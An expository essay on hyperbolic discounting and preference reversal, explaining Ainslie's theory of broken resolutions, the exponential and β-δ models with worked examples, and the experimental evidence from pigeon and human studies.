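# Hyperbolic discounting, preference reversal and broken resolutions

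## Resolutions, temptation and the value of delayed rewards

Hyperbolic discounting is a pattern in which a reward loses much of its value over a short delay and comparatively little over each further delay. Psychologists and behavioral economists use it to explain why people often plan to hold out for the better of two outcomes, then take the worse one when it comes within reach. The American psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed this explanation in the 1970s and later developed it into a wider theory of self-control. He named the theory picoeconomics, the study of bargaining among a person's successive motivational states. In this theory, willpower comes from self-prediction. A person holds out today partly because giving in would lower her expectation of holding out tomorrow.

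Suppose a woman wakes at eight with a headache and decides not to drink that night. Nothing that day surprises her. At eight in the evening there is a bottle of wine on the kitchen counter, as she knew there would be, and she pours a glass and then several more. The next morning she regrets it and again decides not to drink that night.

She has been choosing between a smaller-sooner reward (SS), the evening's drinking, and a larger-later reward (LL), a night's sleep and a clear head the next day, which she judges larger for most of the day. Her decision at breakfast is a resolution, an intention meant to withstand a contrary desire she expects later. An intention to buy bread on the way home is not a resolution, since she does not expect to turn against bread by five o'clock. The lead time is the time left before SS is available: twelve hours at breakfast, two hours at six in the evening,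 and zero when she reaches for the bottle. If her resolution covers every evening, and she treats each one as a test case for those after it, she has made a personal rule. A lapse is a single evening's drinking that breaks the rule.

The novelist John Cheever described much the same cycle in his journals, and Scott-Kakures uses him as the main example in a review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will* (2001). Year after year, Cheever read in his own entries that he was drinking too much. He woke at three in the morning with "the feelings of a temperance worker", and each noon he reached for the whiskey. His knowledge of what whiskey did to him had hardly changed in those hours. This is central to the definition of impulsiveness in Ainslie's (2012) *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*: a temporary preference for an option that is poorer by the person's usual standards,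 without new information about its value. A switch from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one caused by the passage of time alone is a preference reversal.

### Two things called weakness of will

Most people would call the evening's drinking weak-willed, and they could mean either of two things. They could mean that she broke her resolution, in which case the conflict is between what she decided at eight in the morning and what she did at eight in the evening. Or they could mean that she drank while judging that she would do better not to. Philosophers usually call this akrasia, and the conflict lies within a single moment.

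Breaking a resolution and acting against one's judgment can each happen without the other. Suppose a woman has resolved not to drink, but by evening her opinion has changed along with her desire, and she sincerely thinks that a drink is the best thing the evening has to offer. If she drinks, she breaks her resolution but does what she now judges best. Her neighbor, who has never resolved anything about drink, acts against his judgment when he pours himself one while thinking he ought to go to bed. A person can even keep a resolution by acting against his judgment, as when a man who has resolved to fast for a week feels faint on the fifth day, judges that he ought to eat, and goes on fasting.

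The distinction affects what a theory of discounting can explain. A change of preference between morning and evening is a conflict across time, and Scott-Kakures warns that a theory of such conflicts will disappoint readers who wanted an account of akrasia in the strict sense. He also questions whether discount curves explain akrasia or merely represent it. Ainslie does address strict akrasia, by treating the drinker's belief that abstaining would be better as a weak personal rule that has failed to prevail. People frame the rule as a belief, he suggests, because a belief is more stable than a mere policy. Scott-Kakures found this idea intriguing and wished Ainslie had said more about it. But someone could accept everything Ainslie claims about delay and still reject this additional hypothesis about what value judgments are, so broken resolutions test his account more directly.

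### Exponential discounting

To work out how a preference might change with the clock, one needs a discount function, the rule that gives a reward's present value from its size and its delay. The simplest candidate is exponential discounting, in which value falls by the same proportion for each unit of delay:

V = A·δ^D

Here A is the value the reward would have if it came immediately, D is the delay, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of value that remains after each unit of delay. If δ is 0.97 per hour, each hour of delay reduces the remaining value by three percent.

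Give the evening's drinking a value of 6 and the clear day a value of 10, in any units, and let the clear day begin twelve hours after the drinking. At breakfast the two delays are twelve and twenty-four hours. With δ at 0.97, the drinking is then worth 4.16 and the clear day 4.81. At eight in the evening the drinking is worth its full 6 and the clear day 6.94. Both have grown as they came closer, and they have grown by the same factor, so LL is about 16 percent ahead on each occasion. The algebra shows why. With a lead time of L hours, the value of LL divided by the value of SS is

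(10·δ^(L+12)) / (6·δ^L) = (10/6)·δ^12

and L has dropped out. The ratio depends on the two amounts, on the gap between them and on δ. It does not depend on how far away the pair is.

At breakfast, a less patient woman, with δ at 0.95, values the drinking at 3.24 and the clear day at 2.92. In the evening she values them at 6 and 5.40, so she drinks. Her preference was the same at breakfast, so she had no reason to resolve not to drink. With these amounts, anyone with a δ above about 0.958 prefers the clear day at every hour, and anyone with a lower δ always prefers the wine.

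An exponential discounter can be arbitrarily impatient, but she cannot prefer LL every morning, SS every evening, and LL again the next morning while the amounts and δ stay fixed. An economist who wants to keep the formula has to find something else that changed, such as news about the rewards, a shift in her tastes or a surge of appetite. That is easy enough for one bad evening. But news, at least, is a poor explanation for a cycle that repeats daily and that the drinker herself can forecast, because she already has all the relevant information.

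The exponential formula became the standard one even though no one had found that people behave that way. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, trace the subject back to the Scottish economist John Rae, who in 1834 explained saving and spending by a mixture of motives. He thought that people save because they care about their heirs and have habits of self-restraint, and spend because life is uncertain and having a desired thing in front of them excites them. Later writers added other explanations. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, for example, thought that people form an incomplete picture of their future wants, for lack of imagination or effort. In 1937 the American economist Paul Samuelson published a five-page article, "A Note on Measurement of Utility", that used a single parameter, the discount rate, to represent all of these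 motives.

Fievet (2021) argues in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that Samuelson wanted to measure how much satisfaction people get from income, not to produce a theory of choice over time. He wanted units that would allow him to compare differences in satisfaction, not just rank levels of it. His method was to observe how someone spreads a sum of money over a period, which required an assumption about how people discount. He assumed a constant rate "for simplicity". Toward the end of his article, he called the assumption that people maximize such a discounted sum at all "completely arbitrary".

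Economists adopted Samuelson's formula without his reservations. Frederick and colleagues attribute its success to its simplicity and its resemblance to the familiar formula for compound interest. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans raised its standing further by deriving the model from axioms that looked reasonable on the surface, though he didn't claim it was psychologically realistic either. Samuelson had also noticed a real advantage of the model, which is that a person who discounts at a constant rate will stick to her original plan however often she reconsiders it. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, add that the model provides a single standard of welfare. If a person's preferences never conflict over time, nobody has to decide whether the woman's preferences at breakfast or at the kitchen counter reflect her real interests. They also state flatly that the model does not describe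 people accurately.

### From Strotz to Ainslie

The economist Robert Strotz was the first to take the conflict seriously as a consequence of discounting. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined a person who makes the best possible plan for using a fixed stock of goods over time but remains free to revise it. He concluded that the person will generally not stick to the plan, even if everything turns out just as expected.

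Strotz distinguished two reasons a date can matter. I might look forward to champagne on September 26 because that is my birthday, or because it is tomorrow. The weight due to the birthday stays the same as the day approaches, while the weight due to nearness grows. This growth is harmless only if it leaves the relative weights of different dates unchanged. For example, someone dividing his spending between 1957 and 1958 must compare the two years in the same way from 1956 as from 1957. He proved that this condition holds if and only if the discount rate is constant. The cancellation in the drinker's arithmetic therefore occurs only with the exponential formula. Under any other discount function, a person will make some plans and later abandon them even though the facts have not changed.

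Strotz thought that a person who foresees this can respond in two ways. She can precommit by setting up an outside constraint in advance that removes the later temptation or penalizes giving in to it. The drinker, for example, can empty the bottle into the sink at breakfast. Strotz pointed to Christmas clubs, savings schemes that people joined despite their low returns, and said that he took his salary in twelve monthly installments when he could have taken it in nine and earned interest. Or she can give up plans she will not follow and choose the best of those she will. A drinker who does this stops promising herself sober evenings and moves her meetings to the afternoon.

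Precommitment in this sense is aimed at oneself. Ericson and Laibson contrast a smoker who flushes her cigarettes down the toilet with a general who burns the bridge behind his army to impress the enemy. Precommitment also differs from a resolution, which leaves the temptation in place. Earlier writers had noticed such behavior. Alfred Marshall, for example, remarked that the poor bought coal and alcohol in small amounts even though larger amounts would have been cheaper. But according to Ainslie, no one before Strotz had traced the need for commitment to the way people discount delay.

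Strotz drew a curve that gives extra weight to the nearest satisfactions, but he offered no formula for the true discount function. He supported the curve with everyday observation, noting that people who resolve to be good usually plan to start later, saving from next month or giving up drinking after the weekend. He supposed that most of us are born with curves of this shape and learn from our parents to behave as if we discounted at a constant rate. Lapses, in his account, are the "splurges, binges, and extravagances" that follow when we briefly return to the original curve. The account is shrewd, but he had no measurements to support it, and economists did not immediately take it up.

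The measurements came from laboratory research unrelated to saving or temptation. In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein reported what he called the matching law. Subjects who can draw on two streams of reward divide their choices between them in proportion to how frequent, how large and how immediate the rewards are. If equal rewards arrive after five seconds on one side and ten seconds on the other, the quicker side should get about twice as many choices. Doubling the delay halves the reward's pull, whether the delay grows from five seconds to ten or from five minutes to ten. If the pull instead fell by a fixed percentage per second, it would shrink far more over the extra five minutes than over the extra five seconds.

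Ainslie combined the two lines of work. In *Specious Reward*, Ainslie (1975) complained that there had been little speculation about why people undervalue the future. Economists had mostly written it off as improvidence or a defect of will. Freud had described the same conflict as one between a pleasure principle and a reality principle, but without a definite mechanism. Strotz was the exception, but he lacked a discount curve supported by evidence. Ainslie got one by applying the matching law to a single choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, and he drew four predictions from it.

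Measurements of how a reward's value falls with delay should fit a hyperbola, in which value is roughly inversely proportional to delay, better than an exponential curve. If the time between a smaller, sooner reward (SS) and a larger, later one (LL) stays fixed while both draw nearer, then for some pairs of rewards people should prefer LL from a distance and switch to SS when it is close, as the drinker does over the course of a day.

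Hyperbolic discounting predicts that while people still prefer the larger, later reward (LL), they will sometimes do things only to stop themselves from switching to the smaller, sooner one (SS). An exponential discounter would have no reason to empty the bottle to keep herself from drinking in the evening, since she expects her preference to be the same then.

The remaining prediction is that people should be more patient when they bundle, which means choosing between whole series of SS and LL rewards instead of one pair at a time. If a single decision settles all thirty evenings of a month, the woman should be more inclined to choose clear mornings over drinking than when she is deciding only about tonight. Ainslie added that humans don't need to be offered the series as a package. If the woman reads tonight's choice as a forecast of the other twenty-nine, her expectations link the evenings,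 and a personal rule may give her some of the same patience.

By 2012 Ainslie thought studies of people and other animals had largely confirmed the predictions about the shape of the discount curve, preference reversal and precommitment. The fourth prediction, about bundling, had been studied the least, although he thought it mattered most for self-control in practice.

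## How a hyperbolic curve reverses a preference

The matching law suggests that a reward's pull is inversely proportional to its delay. Taken literally, this would give infinite value to anything available immediately. The formula most researchers now use, which the American psychologist James Mazur published in 1987, avoids the problem by adding 1 to the denominator:

V = A/(1 + kD)

V is what the reward is worth now, D is the delay before it arrives, and A is what it would be worth with no delay. The parameter k measures impatience, and its inverse, 1/k, is the delay at which a reward has lost half its value. If k is 0.2 a day, the value falls to half in five days, a third in ten, and a fifth in twenty. An exponential curve that also halved in the first five days would fall to a quarter in ten and a sixteenth in twenty.

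*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* shows that a reward at a delay of D loses value at a rate of k/(1 + kD). With k at 0.2, the rate is 20 percent a day for a reward about to arrive and 4 percent a day for one twenty days away. On an exponential curve, the rate is the same at every delay.

The amounts in these formulas are amounts of satisfaction, not cash. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, call this perhaps the most basic lesson of the standard models of saving. Someone who can freely borrow and save doesn't have to spend a payment on the day it arrives, so however impatient she is, she should take whichever payment is worth more at the going interest rate.

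### Where the two curves cross

Let S and L be the sizes of the smaller-sooner reward (SS) and the larger-later one (LL), let Δ be the gap between them, and let d be the lead time. (In the drinker's arithmetic L was the lead time; from here on it is an amount.) SS arrives after d days and LL after d + Δ days, so their present values are

S/(1 + kd) and L/(1 + k(d + Δ))

The curves cross where these are equal. Multiplying out the denominators gives

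S(1 + kd + kΔ) = L(1 + kd)

Collecting the terms that contain d on the right gives

S(1 + kΔ) − L = kd(L − S)

and dividing by k(L − S) gives the lead time at the crossing:

d* = [S(1 + kΔ) − L] / [k(L − S)]

The person prefers LL at lead times longer than d* and SS at shorter ones. A reversal is possible only if L is greater than S but less than S(1 + kΔ). If L is no greater than S, she prefers SS at every lead time. If L is greater than S(1 + kΔ), she prefers LL even when SS is available immediately.

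Suppose SS is 50, LL is 100 and arrives ten days after SS, and k is 0.2 per day. Then S(1 + kΔ) is 150, so LL falls inside the range, and d* is (150 − 100)/(0.2 × 50), or 5 days. Twenty days before SS is due, SS is worth 50/5 = 10 and LL is worth 100/7 = 14.3, so she plans to wait for LL. Five days before, both are worth 25. When SS arrives, it is worth 50 and LL is worth 33.3, so she takes SS.

Her k stays the same throughout, but the ten-day gap covers a different part of the curve as SS gets closer. Twenty days before SS is due, the gap runs from day 20 to day 30, where the curve is nearly flat, and LL needs to be only 1.4 times the size of SS to make up for the extra wait. When SS is immediate, the gap runs from day 0 to day 10, and LL would have to be three times the size. LL is twice the size of SS, so she prefers LL twenty days ahead but switches to SS once it is immediate.

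The crossing formula also has a shorter form:

d* = SΔ/(L − S) − 1/k

In the example, the first term is ten days and the second, 1/k, is five. Anyone with a k of 0.1 or less never switches to SS, because 1/k is then at least ten days. Someone more impatient switches earlier, but however large her k, she prefers LL when SS is more than ten days away, because 1/k can't be negative. An exponential discounter who is impatient enough, by contrast, prefers SS at any distance. So if people discount hyperbolically, even extremely impatient people sincerely intend to wait while the rewards are still far enough away.

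The amounts matter as much as k does. If LL is 60 instead of 100, the crossing moves out to 45 days before SS. If LL is 140, the crossing comes about thirteen hours before SS, and a resolution would have to hold for only the last half day.

Experimenters can use the same algebra to measure discounting by finding how much later than SS LL can come before the person is indifferent. With these amounts and this k, she will accept five extra days if SS is immediate, ten if it is five days off, and twenty-five if it is twenty days off. An exponential discounter accepts the same number of extra days every time. If LL's delay at indifference is plotted against SS's, exponential discounting therefore gives a slope of 1, while hyperbolic discounting gives a slope equal to the ratio of the larger reward to the smaller, here 2. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*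 adapted a procedure of Mazur's and used this slope to identify the discount function of a simulated agent.

### Why exponential curves do not cross

As the drinker's arithmetic showed, dividing the value of LL by the value of SS for an exponential discounter cancels the lead time and leaves (L/S)·δ^Δ. This ratio is the same at every lead time, so it can't move from one side of 1 to the other, and the two curves never cross. With rewards of 50 and 100 ten days apart, the ratio is 2δ^10. An exponential discounter whose δ is above about 0.933 a day prefers LL at every lead time, and one whose δ is lower always prefers SS.

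Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, reach the same result another way, by comparing the rate at which a reward grows while a person waits with the rate at which she discounts it. If both rates are constant, a person who starts out waiting waits forever. Her preference can reverse only if the two rates change differently over time.

The proof assumes that she applies one δ to both rewards. If δ were 0.90 a day for the smaller reward and 0.92 for the larger, the curves would cross a little over six days ahead, and both would still be exponential. Different rates are plausible, since Tannira and Bettencourt list the lighter discounting of larger rewards among the well-documented departures from the standard model. A reversal is therefore evidence against a single constant rate for both rewards, but it doesn't show that the curve must be a hyperbola.

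### The β-δ model

Economists have mostly preferred a smaller repair to the exponential formula. Quasi-hyperbolic or β-δ discounting leaves it alone except for one extra penalty, β, a number between 0 and 1, on everything that is not immediate:

V = A if D = 0

V = β·δ^D·A if D is greater than 0

The form comes from Phelps and Pollak's *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (1968), which modeled how a generation weighs its own consumption against that of its descendants. β stood for how far the generation's altruism fell short. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson applied the formula to one person, whose selves at different dates take the place of the generations.

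With β at 0.6 and δ at 0.98 a day, a person today values a reward the day after tomorrow at 98 percent of the same reward tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, she values the later reward at only β·δ, or about 59 percent, of the earlier one. Laibson uses this comparison to prove that her preferences are inconsistent over time.

On the rewards of 50 and 100, the two models give these present values:

| Lead time | SS, hyperbolic | LL, hyperbolic | SS, β-δ | LL, β-δ |
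|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 10.0 | 14.3 | 20.0 | 32.7 |
| 10 days | 16.7 | 20.0 | 24.5 | 40.1 |
| 5 days | 25.0 | 25.0 | 27.1 | 44.3 |
| 1 day | 41.7 | 31.3 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| 0 days | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 49.0 |

While both rewards are in the future, β multiplies both and cancels, so LL stays 63 percent ahead. When SS becomes immediate, β no longer applies to it and its value jumps to 50, while LL, still ten days off, is worth 49.0. She switches to SS only at that point, and by a narrow margin.

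*It will be worth it, in the end* illustrates the reversal with both functions and says that they lead to the same behavioral prediction. They do if one compares a near pair of rewards with a distant pair, but their predictions differ for the days in between. Four days ahead, the hyperbolic discounter already prefers SS, while the β-δ discounter still prefers LL by a wide margin.

Laibson chose β-δ because it had the main property of a hyperbola and was nearly as easy to work with as an exponential. O'Donoghue and Rabin say that other economists adopted it largely for the same ease of use and worried at first that it was too restrictive. They report that many economists have since come to think it describes the psychology better than the hyperbola does, because almost all of the inconsistency in people's choices is a bias toward right now.

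Separating β from δ also solves a problem of scale. Suppose someone cares one percent more about today than about tomorrow. If she discounted exponentially, O'Donoghue and Rabin calculate, she would value a year from now at 0.99^365, or 2.6 percent of today, and nobody is that indifferent to next year. In the β-δ model, the steep drop happens once, and δ can then be as gentle as the evidence on long-term saving requires. (The δ of 0.98 a day in the example is far too steep for that purpose. With a realistic δ, very close to 1, β would have to be about a half or lower to produce the same reversal.)

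Ainslie thinks that the β-δ model's drawbacks outweigh this convenience. The model needs an explanation for the jump in value, and the usual one, from the economist George Loewenstein, is that an imminent reward arouses an appetite or emotion. Ainslie agrees that this happens, but he points out that people also procrastinate over dull chores, and that they buy houses against their better judgment over periods longer than anyone can stay aroused. He adds that arousal often results from giving in. Someone who has just found a loophole in her resolution gets excited because she is now going to have what she was resisting.

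He also cites reversals in which neither reward is immediate. People who preferred $50 after one year to $100 after three often lost that preference when both payments were delayed by another three years, to four and six years. In the β-δ model, β applies to all four payments and cancels, so the ratio between the values of the two options, and therefore the preference, should be the same in both choices. A hyperbola with k at 2 a year gives the $50 a value of 16.7 and the $100 a value of 14.3 in the first choice, but 5.6 and 7.7 in the second. Defenders of β-δ can extend the β penalty to cover any moment of arousal, but then, as Ainslie points out, it is no longer clear when the delay starts.

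Ainslie's deeper objection is that the model assumes patience without explaining it. Infants discount steeply, and so do adults who want relief from boredom or noise, so he thinks people must somehow learn the shallow discounting that δ represents. He argues that exponential curves offer no way to get from steep discounting to shallow, while hyperbolic curves do because they have high tails, meaning they keep more value at long delays. The tails matter most when a person adds up the values of a series of rewards.

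O'Donoghue and Rabin cite contrary studies, in which experimenters add a delay to both options and then find little departure from exponential discounting, as one would expect if the bias applies only to immediate rewards. They also admit that few studies had compared the hyperbola with β-δ directly. Psychologists had mostly tested the hyperbola against the exponential, and economists had mostly studied β-δ. Ainslie concedes that returning to the pure hyperbola means giving up unique advance predictions of what a person will choose from her incentives. That is a serious loss for a model of retirement saving, but the timing of the switch seems more important for a theory of broken resolutions, and the two models' predictions of that timing differ by days.

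### Who foresees the reversal

Neither formula specifies whether people foresee that their preferences will change. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) compares two extreme cases. A naive agent believes that his future selves will share his present preferences, while a sophisticated agent knows exactly how her preferences will change. Both have the same β and δ, so they differ only in these beliefs.

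Twenty days ahead, both types prefer LL. The naive agent plans to wait, sees no need to protect the plan, and takes SS when it arrives. The sophisticated agent knows she will take SS too unless she stops herself, so she looks for a way to precommit. If she can't find one, she also takes SS.

How long she can put off precommitting depends on the curve. With the hyperbola, the most she would give up to rule out SS is 4.3 units of present value, about nineteen days before SS is available. That amount shrinks to zero at five days, after which she no longer wants the constraint. In the β-δ model she still wants it the day before SS is available, when LL is worth 48.0 to her and SS 29.4.

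Laibson's main application relies on this last-minute willingness. His consumers foresee their reversals and can hold an asset that they must decide to sell one period before receiving the money. When they decide, the money is still a future reward, so β does not favor spending it. One period of delay is enough in his model, but the hyperbolic discounter in the example would need a delay of more than five days.

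Foresight can also do harm, as O'Donoghue and Rabin show with two stories about a cinema. On four Saturdays, starting this week, it shows a mediocre film, a good one, a great one and a Johnny Depp film, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. With β at one half and δ at 1, a film on any later Saturday counts for half its value.

In one story, a person must miss one of four Saturday films, whose values to the person are 3, 5, 8 and 13, to write a report. Someone with no bias toward the present would miss the first film, which is mediocre. The naive and sophisticated agents both count future losses at half their value. The naive agent compares losing 3 today with losing half of 5 next week, and puts the report off. He delays again when he compares 5 with half of 8, and again when he compares 8 with half of 13, so he has to miss the Depp film on the last Saturday. The sophisticated agent also delays on the first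 Saturday. But on the second, she knows she would delay again on the third, so she compares losing 5 now with losing half of 13, and writes the report.

In the other story, the person has a coupon for just one film. The naive agent passes up the first two because he expects to hold out for Depp, then gives in on the third Saturday and sees the great film, worth 8. The sophisticated agent reasons backward. She knows she would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second she would compare the good film, worth 5, with half of 8, and take the good film. On the first Saturday she therefore compares the mediocre film, worth 3, with half of 5, and uses her coupon on the mediocre film. Because she predicts that she will give in later, she has less reason to wait now. She ends up with 3, while the naive agent gets 8 despite predicting his own behavior wrongly.

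Most people are probably somewhere in between. A partially naive agent knows that she will be biased toward the present but underestimates by how much. A small error can keep her from precommitting when she needs to. In the example, the β-δ discounter switches to SS if her β is below about 0.61. If her β is 0.6 but she believes it is 0.65, she expects to hold out, sees no reason to precommit, and then takes SS.

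It is hard to tell from behavior whether a person is naive or sophisticated. In 1999 O'Donoghue and Rabin took alcohol clinics and Christmas clubs as signs of sophistication, but by 2015 they were warning economists against reading every apparent commitment this way. Someone who keeps buying snacks in small, expensive packages may be limiting how much she eats, or she may believe each time that she won't want many. The same doubt applies to Marshall's example of the poor buying alcohol in small amounts, and Laibson's illiquid assets often pay a premium that would attract a naive investor anyway. The evidence for naivete is more familiar, such as people predicting hundreds of times that they will start a diet tomorrow, which neither an exponential discounter nor a fully sophisticated agent would do.

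Neither extreme leaves much room for resolutions. A completely naive drinker doesn't expect to want a drink in the evening, so what he makes at breakfast is only a plan. A completely sophisticated drinker expects to want one and to give in, so she empties the bottle or doesn't bother resolving. Ainslie objects that the economists' models of self-control either have people put the temptation out of reach before the moment of choice or give them a separate source of willpower. He wants to explain how a person can have the drink in front of her, want it, and turn it down because of what she expects to get from each choice.

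## What experiments show about reversals near the reward

A psychologist who wants to find out whether the drinker's preference reverses between breakfast and evening could try three methods. He could ask her dozens of questions one morning about rewards at different delays and fit a curve to her answers. He could instead ask her that morning to choose between wine tonight and a clear head tomorrow, then between wine a month from now and a clear head the day after, to see whether the extra month makes her more patient. Or he could ask her at breakfast about tonight's choice and ask again at eight that evening.

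Researchers can observe a preference reversal only if a participant returns to choose again between the same two rewards when they are closer. A fitted discount curve can predict a reversal, but the prediction depends on the curve being right. Adding the same delay to both rewards tests whether a participant's patience depends on how far away they are, but she makes both choices in one session, so the test doesn't show whether she later changes her mind. Researchers have often treated all three methods as evidence for the same thing. In *Four days later in Cincinnati*, Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) complain that most tests of reversal have used an added delay and that surprisingly few have followed anyone over time.

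Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, works out exactly what an added-delay test leaves open. Imagine asking a student for three amounts:

- x: today, the smallest payment next week that she would take instead of $100 today
- y: today, the smallest payment in five weeks that she would take instead of $100 in four weeks
- z: four weeks later, the smallest payment the following week that she would take instead of $100 that day

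If y is smaller than x, she is more patient about the distant pair, and an added-delay test detects this. A reversal requires y to be smaller than z. For any amount between y and z, she plans to wait but four weeks later takes the $100. To infer a reversal from the added-delay test, one has to assume that x equals z, meaning that she treats "now or next week" the same way whichever week it is.

That assumption can easily fail. Read and colleagues imagine a teenage boy whose girlfriend has a birthday in three weeks. He prefers $100 now to $110 in four weeks, because the larger sum would come too late for a present. He also prefers $110 in thirty weeks to $100 in twenty-six, since both come after the birthday. These choices make him look biased toward the present, but if someone asks him again in week 26, he will still want to wait for the $110. Doubts about whether the experimenter will pay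 can produce the same pattern.

### Curves fitted on a single day

To fit a discount curve, an experimenter finds the amount of money now that a person values as much as, say, £1,000 in six months, then repeats the question for other delays. Mazur's hyperbola usually fits the resulting points closely, and in many studies it has fitted them better than an exponential. *In search of the preference reversal zone* (Glautier, Eisenbarth and Macaskill, 2022) examines whether such a curve also predicts when a person's preference will reverse.

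In one experiment, people recruited online chose between hypothetical sums of money. They answered eighty questions twice each, choosing between various sums available immediately and either £820 or £1,000 after a delay of one week to two years. A program then immediately calculated each person's discount rates and wrote new questions for that person. For some of these questions, the rates predicted that the person would choose the £1,000 when both sums were some way off, but the £820 once it was available immediately.

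In a study of 107 participants, Glautier and colleagues found little evidence that either hyperbolic or exponential curves could predict where preferences would switch. They had given each sum its own discount rate, so the exponential curves could cross too. The hyperbolic curves predicted the switches somewhat better, but the exponential curves generally fitted the original answers more closely, contrary to many earlier studies.

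In an experiment published in 2010, Kable and Glimcher added sixty days to both options. Where a person's hyperbola predicted a switch, most people kept their original choice, and those who switched were as likely to move in one direction as the other. The curves have predicted differences between groups better. Smokers discount more steeply than nonsmokers on average, and Pope and colleagues found in 2019 that smokers needed a longer added delay before they preferred the larger-later reward (LL). So k may help identify who is more prone to take the smaller-sooner reward (SS), but it has not predicted well the lead time at which any one person will take it.

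### The same delay added to both rewards

*Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement* (Ainslie and Herrnstein, 1981) reports the classic animal experiment. Six hungry pigeons chose between a green key and a white key. Pecking the green key gave two seconds of access to food after a delay of D seconds, and pecking the white key gave four seconds of access after D + 4 seconds. Each trial lasted a minute whatever the bird did, so choosing the quicker food did not bring the next trial sooner.

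With D at a hundredth of a second, all six birds preferred the smaller reward. Ainslie and Herrnstein then tried delays of up to twelve seconds, raising D in steps for three birds and lowering it in steps from twelve seconds for the others. Every bird switched to the larger reward on most or all trials at some value of D below eight seconds. When D went back to a hundredth of a second, four of the six returned to the smaller reward, while the other two kept choosing the larger one every time. The procedure took 320 sessions over eleven months.

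The crossing formula gives a rough check on these numbers. With amounts of 2 and 4 and a gap of four seconds, d* is 4 − 1/k seconds, so a hyperbolic discounter should switch before D reaches four seconds, however impatient it is. A bird that switched later would have to value four seconds of food at less than twice the value of two seconds, which is plausible. The two birds that never went back are harder to explain, because a fixed curve requires them to return, but they may have acquired a habit of waiting.

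Ainslie values the animal experiments because neither suggestion nor culture can explain their results. Pigeons also have no savings to influence their choices. But the evidence still comes from adding a delay. Each bird was offered new pairs of rewards under a new schedule and never got to reconsider an earlier pair.

An earlier experiment is closer to the drinker's situation. In *Impulse control in pigeons* (1974), Ainslie gave pigeons a small amount of food at once if they pecked a key and a larger amount later if they left it alone. Most pecked on more than 95 percent of trials. He then added a key of a different color earlier in the trial, and pecking it kept the tempting option from appearing. Three of the ten birds pecked this key consistently. These three left it alone when it did not block the temptation, so the color wasn't what attracted them.

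A bird that was going to wait for the larger reward anyway would have gained nothing by pecking the early key. These three most likely preferred the larger, later reward early in the trial but would have taken the smaller, sooner one a little later. By pecking the early key they were precommitting, as the drinker does when she empties the bottle. The other seven birds never learned to do this, and Ainslie claimed only that such learning is possible.

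Adding a delay can have a very large effect on people's choices. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995), Kirby and Herrnstein offered 36 people choices between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one. As both delays shrank, 34 people switched from the larger reward to the smaller. Read and colleagues cite another 1995 experiment, by Keren and Roelofsma, in which people chose between a smaller payment and a larger one four weeks later. When the smaller payment was immediate, 82 percent preferred it, but only 37 percent did when it was 26 weeks away.

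Other studies have found this pattern in far fewer participants. Halevy's survey of them includes one in which 54 percent of participants were more patient about distant pairs, one with between 31 and 41 percent, and one, by Andreoni and Sprenger, with 17 percent. Andreoni and Sprenger put a short delay before the sooner payment, as economists often do, so that both payments would be equally uncertain and equally troublesome to collect. Halevy finds the results of such experiments inconclusive. The delay also means that neither payment is immediate, so a β-δ discounter cannot be distinguished from an exponential one.

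### The same people, asked again

The follow-up test with the clearest result used snacks. Read and van Leeuwen (1998, *Predicting Hunger*) told employees of banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam that they would get a free snack in a week. The employees chose in advance from apples, bananas, chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. A week later the experimenters came back with all of the snacks and asked each person which one they wanted now. Many felt obliged to stick to their first choice, so the experimenters told them they could have anything and showed them a list with names but no choices on it.

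Of the 200 people, 99 had chosen fruit in advance, and 70 of those 99 now took a chocolate bar or a salty snack. Of the 101 who had chosen an unhealthy snack, only 5 changed to fruit.

Although both snacks would arrive at the same moment, Read and van Leeuwen count the chocolate as SS because each snack brings a stream of consequences, and more of the chocolate's value comes early. In their invented example, the fruit is worth 25 now and 200 later, the chocolate is worth 100 now and 100 later, β is one half and δ is 1. For someone about to eat, the fruit is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the chocolate 100 + 50 = 150. A week earlier, β applies to all the consequences, so the fruit is worth 112.5 and the chocolate 100.

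People might also have switched because they failed to foresee how hungry they would be. To test this, Read and van Leeuwen asked half the employees for their advance choice just after lunch and half late in the afternoon, then returned at one of those times for the final choice. Both current hunger and the hunger people could expect affected the advance choice. But many employees who were equally hungry both times, or had just had lunch both times, still switched to the unhealthy snack, even though they could have predicted their later wishes from their present ones. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette.

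Read and van Leeuwen also noticed a hint that planning helps. Among people who were hungry when the snacks arrived, 4 of the 50 who had planned while hungry ended up with fruit, compared with 6 of the 50 who had planned after lunch, when more of them had planned on fruit. Among people who had just eaten, the numbers were 9 and 15. These differences are small, and the researchers looked for them only after seeing the data.

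Fourteen years later, Read and his new coauthors were more cautious about what the snacks had shown. The experimenters had observed that people changed their minds, but had assumed that fruit offers less pleasure now and more benefit later. If someone always books a table at a Thai restaurant and then goes to a Greek one, we would not call it hyperbolic discounting unless we had a separate reason to think that the rewards of Greek food come sooner. The assumption seems much safer for chocolate and apples, but interpreting the snack choices as hyperbolic discounting still partly depends on it.

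Another well-known case is weaker evidence. In a 1984 study, many women who had planned to give birth without anesthesia changed their minds during labor, and psychologists have widely cited this as a hyperbolic reversal. Read and colleagues point out that almost all of those who switched were having their first child. They may have changed their minds because they learned how much labor hurt, not because of hyperbolic discounting.

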